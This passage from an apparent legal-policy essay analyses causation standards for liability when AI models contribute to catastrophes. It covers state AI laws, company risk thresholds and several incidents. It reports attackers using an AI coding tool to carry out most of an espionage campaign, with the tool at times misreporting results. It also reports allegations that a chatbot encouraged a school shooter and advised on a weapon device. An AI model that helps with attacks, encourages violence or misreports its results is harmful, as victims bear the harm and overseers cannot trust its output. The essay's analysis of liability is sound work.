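The closest AI case would be attackers who got working attack code from both A and B, used one version, and deleted the evidence of which. Under *Fairchild*'s reasoning, the families could recover from both developers if both had been negligent. But a court might refuse to extend the exception that far. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have caused the blindness. The House of Lords would not infer that the oxygen was responsible merely because it had added to the risk. Two similar models resemble two employers' asbestos, but *Wilsher* is the closer comparison when the possible causes are as different as a model, a manual and a corrupt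 engineer.

### From "materially enabled" to "materially contribute"

American AI laws have moved toward the looser standards in this range. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered critical harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists among these harms mass casualties from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. V1 could therefore have qualified as a critical harm even if people directed every step, as long as 60 deaths counted as mass casualties.

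SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to make critical harms reliably traceable to their models. This duty, which SB 53 lacks, would have helped in applying every standard that requires a causal finding.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, replaced "caused or materially enabled" with "materially contribute". "Enabled" suggests that the attackers could not have acted without the model, while a model can contribute to an attack that would have happened anyway. The looser causal wording came with lighter duties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments to the bill removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers had less reason to resist a broad causal term in a law about transparency than in one that made them pay for the harm.

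New York started with stricter wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used "caused or materially enabled" and added three conditions for a harm inflicted by an intervening person:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
- A different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

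V1 might have failed the second condition. A deadly attack on a power grid is a foreseeable result of releasing A, but it is hardly probable if only a handful of A's millions of users would ever attempt one. The third condition in effect brought back a necessity test, and V2 might also have failed it because a better filter on A would only have sent the attackers to B.

These conditions were still in the act when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it lacked "adequate specificity" and agreed changes with the legislature. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. This removed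 the conditions and aligned New York's standard with California's. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the shared standard as broad.

Broad causal wording can protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced that February as SB 3444, also covers harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model, but it would shield developers from liability for them. A developer would qualify if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A definition that covers more harms therefore widens the protection. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). SB 3444 is separate from SB 315, which became law in July.

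Federal law could change these standards. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026), in the same week as a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. If Congress copied the California definition, "materially contribute" would become the national standard. The AI LEAD Act, a separate Senate proposal, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. It is unclear whether the Trump administration, which has ordered challenges to state AI laws, would support that bill, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

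### What "materially" could mean

AGORA's copy of SB 53 has definitions of "property" and "model weight" but none of "materially contribute", and New York's amended act leaves the same gap. Three readings are plausible:

| Reading of "materially" | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than trivially | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To a large degree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Enough to change the outcome | Yes | No | No | No |

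The third reading equates material contribution with the but-for test, and the wording of SB 53 counts against it. The act separately excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere. If "materially contribute" already required necessity, that exclusion would be largely redundant, because attackers who could easily find the same information elsewhere would not have needed the model. *Burrage* also counts against this reading, since Scalia noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a weaker test, and California's legislators did choose "contribute". His reasoning about a federal criminal law does not bind a court interpreting a California civil one, but the same difference in ordinary meaning applies.

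Reporting deadlines are another reason to prefer the first reading. Suppose an AI system shut down the grid without meaningful human oversight, which met the statute's conduct requirement. Investigators might be able to establish from logs within New York's 72-hour deadline that the system had made a real contribution, but finding out what the attackers would have done without it might take months.

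Under the first reading, developers may have to report incidents in which their models did very little. Scalia's objection also still applies, since nobody can specify where "trivial" ends. If a model saved attackers two days in a six-month project, two careful developers could disagree about whether its help was trivial. A regulator could reduce the problem with worked examples, and New York's act gives the state's financial regulator power to make rules.

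The definition also applies before release, when a developer has no incident to examine and must estimate whether its model "will materially contribute" to a catastrophe. An uplift trial could provide evidence, but the statutes do not set a minimum increase in the attackers' chance of success.

### Company thresholds

Meta's thresholds have moved in a similar direction. In the 2025 version of its framework, Meta rated a model's risk as "critical" if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a sequence of steps that could lead to a catastrophe. It rated the risk as "high" if the model gave significant uplift but did not enable any such scenario. Under a literal reading, model A in V2 fits neither category. Its risk was not "high" because it could enable the whole attack, and it was not "critical" because model B could do so too.

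In the 2025 framework, Meta also wrongly inferred that if a model did not uniquely enable an essential step, that step would still be a barrier and nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe. This is true if the model cannot perform the step, but not if both the model and a rival can, as V2 shows.

In the current version, Meta closes the gap by rating a model's risk as high if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario, whether or not another model could do the same. Meta still rates the risk as critical if deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk. It now also gives a critical rating if the model's continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, even before release.

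Meta does not define "substantially contribute" in general, but it gives a test for hacking. A model that solves less than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, is at most moderate risk. A model that scores higher faces harder tests, and the risk is high if, for example, it can break into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any alarms. These tests measure only what the model can do. The comparison with a world without AI comes from Meta's scenarios, some of which require an attack to be much cheaper or faster than would be feasible without frontier AI.

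Other developers use similar language. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 rates a capability as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if it could create unprecedented new ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one of its thresholds at a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of mass casualties. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 comes closest to a necessity test because it refers to uplift that results in additional expected harm. None of the three requires the model to be the only tool that could have this effect. In V2, A could therefore reach the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds whether or not B existed. Whether A reaches Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the comparison world includes B.

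### Should duties depend on necessity?

The main argument for requiring necessity is fairness. If the 60 people would have died a week later anyway, making A's developer pay for 60 full lives would make it an insurer against a danger it could not remove. Liability might also lead the developer to withdraw a useful product without saving anyone.

This argument is much weaker when all the developers can act, because a necessity rule then lets each rely on the others' carelessness. Suppose that in V3 each developer can prevent its model's attack by installing a $1 million filter, and that damages are $10 million per death, or $600 million in total. If two developers are both held liable, each pays half. Assume also that courts do not treat the attackers' crimes as an excuse for the developers.

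| Does A have the filter? | Does B have the filter? | Cost to A's developer under a but-for rule | Cost to A's developer under a contribution rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | $0 | $300 million |
| No | Yes | $600 million | $600 million |
| Yes | No | $1 million | $1 million |
| Yes | Yes | $1 million | $1 million |

Under the but-for rule, a developer that expects its rival to go without a filter saves $1 million by doing the same. If both reason this way, neither pays anything and 60 people die. The but-for rule can also support a good outcome, because if both have filters, a developer that removed its own would become the sole necessary cause and owe $600 million. A contribution rule is more reliable because each developer does better with a filter, whatever the other does.

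Another argument against requiring necessity is that it is hard to prove. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that opacity at AI developers makes it hard to establish liability when harm occurs, and proposes much fuller safety documentation. Better records would help the families prove that A contributed, because they could show what A did for the attackers. But they can't show what the attackers would have done if A had refused, so the families would still lack the most important evidence under a rule that requires necessity.

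Some catastrophes are also too large for liability to deter properly under any causal standard. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people take too little care when they could cause more damage than they can pay for, because they ignore the excess. A large developer could pay $600 million. If a model contributed to a million deaths, damages at the same rate would be $10 trillion, which no company could pay.

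This is a strong reason to impose duties before release. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the event is inadequate by itself and perverse in some respects, especially because society relies on developers to discover the risks. For example, a developer that studies how its model could help attack a grid may create the evidence that later proves its negligence. Ramakrishnan would have government bodies or neutral experts check developers' work in advance.

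Duties to test, secure and report should therefore not depend on proof of necessity, because they apply before anyone can know which variant will occur, and an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missed catastrophe. There is a better case for considering necessity in V2, when a court decides how much to award for harm that the same victims would have suffered soon afterward. The table supports using contribution to decide whether a developer is liable at all, at least when the other contributors could also have taken precautions.

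### Presumptions of causation

Lawmakers can keep the but-for test and change who has to prove causation. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in 2022, would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had influenced an AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault and the influence was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. In the grid case, the families could have relied on the presumption to connect a negligent filter with A's answers, but not to connect those answers with the blackout. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

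The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further and explicitly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A court must presume that a defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. It must also presume causation if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut either presumption. Courts can also order the developer to disclose evidence. The involvement of a third party, such as an attacker, does not reduce the developer's liability.

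These rules would help most when nobody knows whether V1 or V2 happened. The families would have to show that A was defective, perhaps because its filter failed, and the developer would then have to prove that the attackers would have succeeded without the defect. Developers can fairly object that they know no more about what the attackers would have done than the families do. A presumption does not produce the missing evidence, so some developers would pay for harm their models did not cause. Wrongly holding a developer liable may still be better than wrongly denying the families compensation if the developer decided what records to keep, but this justification does not apply to an open-weight model running on the attackers' own computers.

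A presumption also makes little difference in V3. No one disputes that the blackout would have happened without A, so the developer can use that fact to rebut the presumption unless national law relaxes the but-for test for such cases.

### Proportional and market-share liability

Another approach makes each defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. If the probability of necessity is 0.75 and the loss is $600 million, A's developer pays $450 million. This avoids the abrupt change in liability at 50% under the doubling rule and gives developers a reason to reduce even small risks.

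English courts already award damages in proportion to added risk in a few cases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a man had died of lung cancer after six employers exposed him to asbestos. The trial judge applied the *Fairchild* exception and made each employer pay in proportion to the risk it had added. The claimant appealed for full damages and lost. The six employers accounted for only about 35% of the man's exposure, so most of the loss went uncompensated.

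Market-share liability solves a narrower problem, in which the claimant knows what product caused the harm but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, and sued its makers. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took.

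Suppose we know the attackers used one of three models, with market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, but they destroyed the evidence of which one. The developers would pay $300 million, $180 million and $120 million respectively. Any developer whose logs proved that the attackers had never used its model would owe nothing, so developers would have a reason to keep good records.

Every company's DES had the same formula, so market share was a fair measure of the risk each company had created. AI models differ greatly in their abilities and safeguards, which seriously weakens the analogy. A company with strict filters and hundreds of millions of ordinary users would pay more than a small company whose unprotected model attracted most of the criminals. Shares of known misuse would be a better measure, but the companies that look hardest for misuse will find the most and so be assigned larger shares.

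Both methods deal with uncertainty, not redundancy. In V3, the probability that A was necessary for the deaths is zero, so liability proportional to that probability is also zero. A court would instead have to divide the loss by contribution, for example half each in V3 and a fifth each in V4.

### Strict liability

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) recommends it for the largest AI developers, partly because victims cannot see the design and safety decisions they would have to criticize in a negligence claim. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has also drafted model laws for US states.

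The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers liable for all catastrophic harm "caused by" a frontier model, regardless of fault. The 60 deaths in the grid case fall below the Act's threshold of 100 deaths, but the Act also covers significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers could not argue in their defense that a model had acted on its own or unexpectedly.

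The draft does not define "caused". A court would probably start with the but-for test, so A's developer would be liable in V1 even if it had taken every precaution, but could still avoid liability in V2 by pointing to B. In V3 the result would depend on whether the state followed the Restatement's rule for two sufficient causes. Removing fault from a claim makes the causal test more important, because contesting causation becomes the developer's main defense.

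The bill would make every frontier developer in a model's "chain of development" liable for the whole loss. Those who paid could recover from the others according to each one's causal contribution. The chain includes the developer of a base model that someone else adapted, but excludes anyone whose part was too remote to be a proximate cause. This would help the families if B's developer had built B from A, but it would not connect the separate developers in V3 and V4. The Future of Life Institute's companion draft, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would instead treat frontier models as products and allow joint liability across the AI supply chain.

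Gabriel Weil, a law professor, combines strict liability with punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil argues that because nobody can collect damages after a sufficiently large catastrophe, courts should charge developers for that risk when a system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1 in 10 chance of a related but much smaller incident. If a court awards $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller incident, the developer's expected payment before release is also $1 billion. The developer then has a financial reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though it could never pay the damages from one.

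Courts would have difficulty estimating a 1 in 10,000 risk, and a tenfold error in the estimate would change the award tenfold. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller incident did $10 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 1,000 times the compensation. Legislation might give courts a firmer basis for such awards, but Weil's proposal would still depend on causation. A developer could avoid the entire award by showing that the smaller incident would have happened without its model.

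## Testing necessity in a particular incident

Most of these standards leave somebody to work out what one system did in one event. An investigator can build the comparison world for that event in five steps:

1. Fix the timeline.
2. List what the system supplied.
3. Find out what the user already knew or could have got elsewhere.
4. Work out what each person in the chain would have done.
5. State the uncertainty that remains.

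The timeline can settle much of the question of necessity, because nothing that happened before the attackers first used model A can have depended on it. If they stole passwords to the grid's network in October and opened their account with A in November, they did not need A for the theft.

The list of what A supplied should separate information, finished work such as code, actions that A took itself, and encouragement, because a substitute for one may not replace another. For example, a manual can supply information but not encouragement. The list should also show what the attackers used. If A wrote 40 scripts and the attackers ran two, the other 38 probably did not contribute to the blackout.

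For each item the attackers used, the investigator estimates the chance that they would have obtained it without A. Suppose they needed a map of the control network and a working exploit. Without A, they had a 90% chance of drawing the map themselves and a 30% to 80% chance of finding or buying an exploit. If those chances are independent, the attack would have succeeded without A between 27% and 72% of the time, so the probability that it needed A is between 0.28 and 0.73. That range includes 0.5, so the investigator cannot say whether the attack probably needed A. To settle that, the investigator needs better evidence about the exploit, since better evidence about the map would not be enough.

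The chain of people includes those who might have stopped the attack, such as the grid's operators, the developer's moderators and the police. They may also behave differently in the comparison world. If A refuses to help, the attacker might ask a colleague instead, and the colleague might report the request.

### Tumbler Ridge: the chatbot's answers

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police at first counted about 27 injured. Even if every injury had been serious, the number of victims killed or seriously injured would be about 35, below the catastrophic threshold of more than 50. Help with a shooting also falls outside the kinds of conduct that SB 53 covers.

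OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations involving gun violence, but had not told the police. Victims' families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government have since filed 41 lawsuits against the company and its chief executive in federal court in California. OpenAI asked the judge in November to dismiss them all, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on causation yet.

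The lawsuits rely on two different counterfactuals. In one, ChatGPT never gave the shooter the help that the plaintiffs allege. In the other, ChatGPT behaved as it did, but OpenAI called the police.

| Disputed point | Plaintiffs | OpenAI | Evidence that could decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | They helped and encouraged the shooter | ChatGPT refused her more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times | Complete logs, and proof of what she used in the attack |
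| An update in fall 2025 | It made violent content easier to get | She disliked the new version, said she would use other AI tools, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less | Dated logs, and her accounts with other AI services |
| The decision in June 2025 not to call the police | Staff saw a credible threat and recommended a call | The chats did not meet its threshold, and it had no legal duty to warn | Internal review records, and what police did with similar reports |

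OpenAI's figures come from a less redacted version of its motion. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes that version. OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively.

To test the claim about ChatGPT's answers, an investigator keeps the shooter and her access to guns in the comparison world but replaces the disputed answers with refusals. Some of those answers were about weapons. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the logs released on December 8, but withheld those with "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making weapons.

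The shooter had already made the device when ChatGPT praised it, so she did not need the praise to make it. The later advice could have mattered only if she used the device in the attack, which the public reports do not establish. If she did use it, the advice might have affected how many people she shot, and an investigator would have to apply the but-for test to each victim. The advice is much less likely to have been necessary for the shooting to happen at all, since people have attacked schools with ordinary guns for decades without a chatbot's technical help.

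The plaintiffs have a more plausible argument about the shooter's state of mind. Corley described a central issue as how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health, including its alleged answers to requests for violent sexualized fantasies. Claims Journal (2026) quotes Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, telling reporters that this was "not someone typing into Google". That is a fair objection to using a search engine as the baseline, because a search engine does not encourage anyone. But other chatbots and online groups can, so they belong in the comparison world too. An investigator would want to know whether her plans became more definite after particular exchanges, or whether she had already formed them and was only describing them to ChatGPT.

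OpenAI's count of refusals is, by itself, little evidence of whether the shooter needed ChatGPT's help. If she made 1,800 dangerous requests and ChatGPT refused them all, it gave her nothing. If she made 2,000, it answered 200, and a few of those answers might have been enough to make a difference. The count may even hurt OpenAI on the claim about the police, because a user who triggers so many refusals is easier to notice. How much it hurts depends on how many of the refusals came before June 2025.

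Her stated move to other AI tools is a version of the substitution argument. It would help OpenAI considerably if another chatbot gave her the same encouragement before the attack. But her statement does not prove that she switched, or that the other tools would have encouraged her as readily. Switching also would not undo any influence ChatGPT had already had on her. And a 90% drop can still leave a lot of use, since someone who had been sending 100 messages a day would still be sending 10.

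On the public evidence, the claim that the shooting needed ChatGPT's technical help is weak. It is much harder to say whether the shooting needed ChatGPT's encouragement, and the full logs may not be enough to tell.

### Tumbler Ridge: the call OpenAI did not make

Too many omissions pass the but-for test, since many different people could have stopped the shooter. Lawyers narrow down these omissions by asking who had a duty to act. American law generally doesn't require people to warn others about a dangerous person unless they have a special relationship to that person or to the potential victims.

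Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had such a duty because ChatGPT played a therapist's role for the shooter. He relies on the California rule for psychotherapists from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If the judge agrees that OpenAI had no duty, she may never consider what a call would have achieved.

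*Tarasoff* shows why that question is difficult. A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man but released him after deciding he was rational. He killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten, and it let her family pursue a claim because nobody had warned her or them. If the Tumbler Ridge chats named no target, OpenAI could have warned only the police.

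OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that its global affairs team overruled them. British Columbia makes a similar allegation against the company's leaders, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If this is true, the comparison world requires only the small change of executives accepting their staff's advice.

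OpenAI describes events differently. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the company had considered calling the police and decided against it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister that February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning. She added that the company would refer the same account to the police under its newer rules, which allow for users who never mention a target, method or date. Her statement makes it easier to argue that a referral was a reasonable option in June 2025, but it does not show that a referral would have prevented the shooting.

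For the call to have prevented the shooting, the RCMP would have had to take the report seriously, find legal grounds to act, remove the guns or get her into treatment, and keep her from obtaining other guns for eight months. Suppose each of those four steps had an 80% chance of success, given the ones before it. The call would then have had a 41% chance of preventing the shooting, which is too low for a finding of "more likely than not". At 85% each, the chance rises to 52%. These figures are invented, but they show that a small disagreement about each step can change the finding.

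After the shooting, the RCMP said that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns, which were later returned to their lawful owner. OpenAI could argue that another visit would have achieved no more than the earlier ones, while the families could argue that a report about violent chats, added to that history, would have given officers a much better reason to take the guns and keep them. Both arguments are reasonable, and the RCMP's records of how its officers handled similar reports would help to decide between them.

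California courts have rejected claims for lack of this kind of evidence. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), three men attacked a delivery worker at an apartment complex. The California Supreme Court assumed that the owners had been careless about security, but ruled against the worker because she could not show that guards or working gates would have kept the men out. Nobody had identified the men, who might have lived there. The Tumbler Ridge families are in a better position because the attacker's identity is known and there are extensive records of her life.

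An investigator should also test whether a later warning would have prevented the shooting. The shooter opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after police released her name. Closing that account might have done little, because she could have opened a third. But if OpenAI had found it in January 2026 and seen more definite plans, it could have given the police stronger grounds to act. To prevent the shooting, the police would then have had to restrain her for weeks instead of months.

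A rule that would have prevented this shooting might still be a bad rule. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, favors more disclosure of companies' practices over wider reporting of users. If a lower threshold produced 10,000 reports a year and one of them concerned a future killer, the police would have to investigate 9,999 other people and might still miss the killer. That is a strong consideration for a legislature, but it has less force in a lawsuit over an account that OpenAI's own staff had already reviewed and allegedly considered dangerous.

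### Intervening crimes and foreseeability

A killer's free choice may break the chain of legal causation even if the deaths would not have happened without a chatbot. A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, raises this problem. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

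An intervening crime does not always break the chain of causation. In *Vining v. Avis Rent-A-Car Systems* (1977), someone stole a rental car that Avis had left at an airport with the keys in the ignition, then crashed it and injured another driver. The Florida Supreme Court let the injured driver sue because a jury could find that theft was foreseeable in an area with many car thefts. Leaving the keys was careless mainly because someone might steal the car, so it would have been odd to let the theft excuse Avis.

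Whether a shooting was foreseeable depends on how narrowly a court frames the question. OpenAI can say that it had no way to foresee this gunman's attack on this campus, while the widow can say that any developer with hundreds of millions of users should expect a few of them to plan murders. The narrow framing suits a claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody, since nobody can warn about a plan they don't know about. If the claim is instead that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to refuse to help plan murders, the broad framing is suitable, because a filter protects against attackers the developer can't identify.

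The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can satisfy even a fairly narrow version of the foreseeability test if they prove that reviewers saw a credible threat in a particular account. But a foreseeable crime might still have happened without the chatbot. For example, a developer could foresee that a user will ask for directions to a campus, but the user could get the same directions from a map.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The Florida widow disputes a similar argument, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. If the courts accept this defense, they may dismiss the cases without deciding whether either attack would have happened without ChatGPT.

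### The Minab school strike

An American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shortly after the war began on February 28, 2026, killed about 120 children. That death toll, unlike that of the shootings, far exceeds the size threshold for catastrophic harm. SB 53 would probably still not apply, because it excludes risk from lawful federal government activity and because people reportedly approved the targets.

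US forces were using Maven, a Palantir military system that combines intelligence with AI to help select targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed ignored warnings, outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

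Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. But a person's approval does not show that the AI was unnecessary. If an officer approves a target because the software recommends it, the strike may depend on both.

Whether the strike needed AI depends largely on what replaces it in the comparison world.

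| Comparison world | Would the strike have happened? |
|---|---|
| People choose targets from the same data at the same pace | Probably |
| People choose targets from the same data more slowly | Uncertain |
| The AI system uses current data | Probably not |
| The AI system stays, but officers act on the warnings | Probably not, if the warnings concerned this building |

According to press analyses of satellite images, the school building was once part of a neighboring military base. If the intelligence file still described it as military, a human planner who relied on the file would probably have made the same mistake. The outdated data therefore looks more clearly necessary for the deaths than the AI does.

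The best argument that AI was necessary is the speed of the strikes. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 50 teams shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target, which may or may not be enough to compare an old file with a recent photograph. Without AI, planners might have struck fewer targets and checked each one more carefully, or never reached the school building. But militaries prepare many targets long before a war starts. If planners had approved the building months earlier, the pace of the first day would be weak evidence of how they chose it.

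The Pentagon could test this by giving the original file to 20 teams of planners who work without AI, mixed in with ordinary files so that nobody recognizes the case. If 18 teams approved the target under the original time pressure, the estimated probability that the strike needed AI would be about 0.1. Repeating the exercise with more time per file would show how much the speed mattered. Planners who remember Minab may be more careful than their colleagues were in February, so the test would tend to overstate how often people would have caught the mistake.

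### The 2025 espionage campaign

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The campaign killed nobody, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so it falls below the catastrophic threshold.

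The individual intrusions probably could have happened without AI. Skilled government hackers had broken into similar organizations for years, and this group relied mainly on standard hacking tools that anyone can download. Claude also sometimes slowed the attackers down by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as discoveries, so they had to check its results.

The scale of the campaign, however, may have depended on AI. If the 80% to 90% refers to hours of skilled labor, the same staff without AI could have attacked only three to six of the 30 organizations in the same time, so at least 24 of the attempts needed AI. A government could have assigned more people or spent more months on the job, but either would have used more of its resources.

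Even so, the successful intrusions may all have been possible without AI. A group that could attack only six organizations without it would presumably have started with those it most wanted to enter. If those were also the ones it did enter, AI made no difference to the victims. If the group succeeded against a few poorly defended organizations that it would not have had time to try without AI, then AI was necessary for all of those intrusions. Anthropic's report does not give outsiders enough information to tell which happened. A regulator could reasonably conclude that AI made the campaign much larger, but a court hearing one victim's claim would still need to know how high that victim ranked among the attackers' targets.

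Anthropic could see only the activity on its own service, so it could not know whether the group also used other models. Outside security researchers complained that the report left out the technical traces they needed to look for the same attackers elsewhere.

### The evidence that is missing

In all of these cases, the people asking about causation don't hold the best evidence; someone else does. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that, according to British Columbia's attorney general, OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents for a separate investigation, and that OpenAI challenged the order in court. Corley's ruling will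 make much of the chat history public, ten months after the shooting.

Companies can also delete logs before anyone asks for them. In a separate copyright case, news organizations have accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Companies have good reasons to delete most conversations, since keeping them all would expose many innocent users to leaks. A narrower rule would require a company to preserve the records of any account it bans for violence, along with its reviewers' notes and its reasons for calling or not calling the police.

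To find out how the model would have responded under different conditions, investigators need the exact version of the model, its instructions and its filter settings on the relevant dates, as well as the conversations. They could then send the model the same requests with a repaired filter and see which answers changed.

Records of a suspect's use of other tools are harder to collect. Police can search the suspect's devices and ask other AI companies for accounts under the same name, email address or phone number. This would be the obvious way to check OpenAI's claim that the Tumbler Ridge shooter moved elsewhere. With an open-weight model, the only traces may be on the user's own computer.

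If the user never tried another tool, investigators have to test what it would have supplied. They could send the important requests to the other models available at the time. Graders who don't know which model wrote each answer could then judge whether it would have been as useful as the one the user got. Because models respond differently from one attempt to the next, one refusal is weak evidence that a model wouldn't have helped. If another model gives useful help on 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 97% chance of getting it at least once. Investigators would also need people to try the same requests with only a search engine and the same amount of time, to measure what the user could have found without AI.

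Investigators should run these tests soon after the incident. Developers update and withdraw their hosted models, so a court in 2029 may be unable to test what a rival chatbot would have answered in January 2026.
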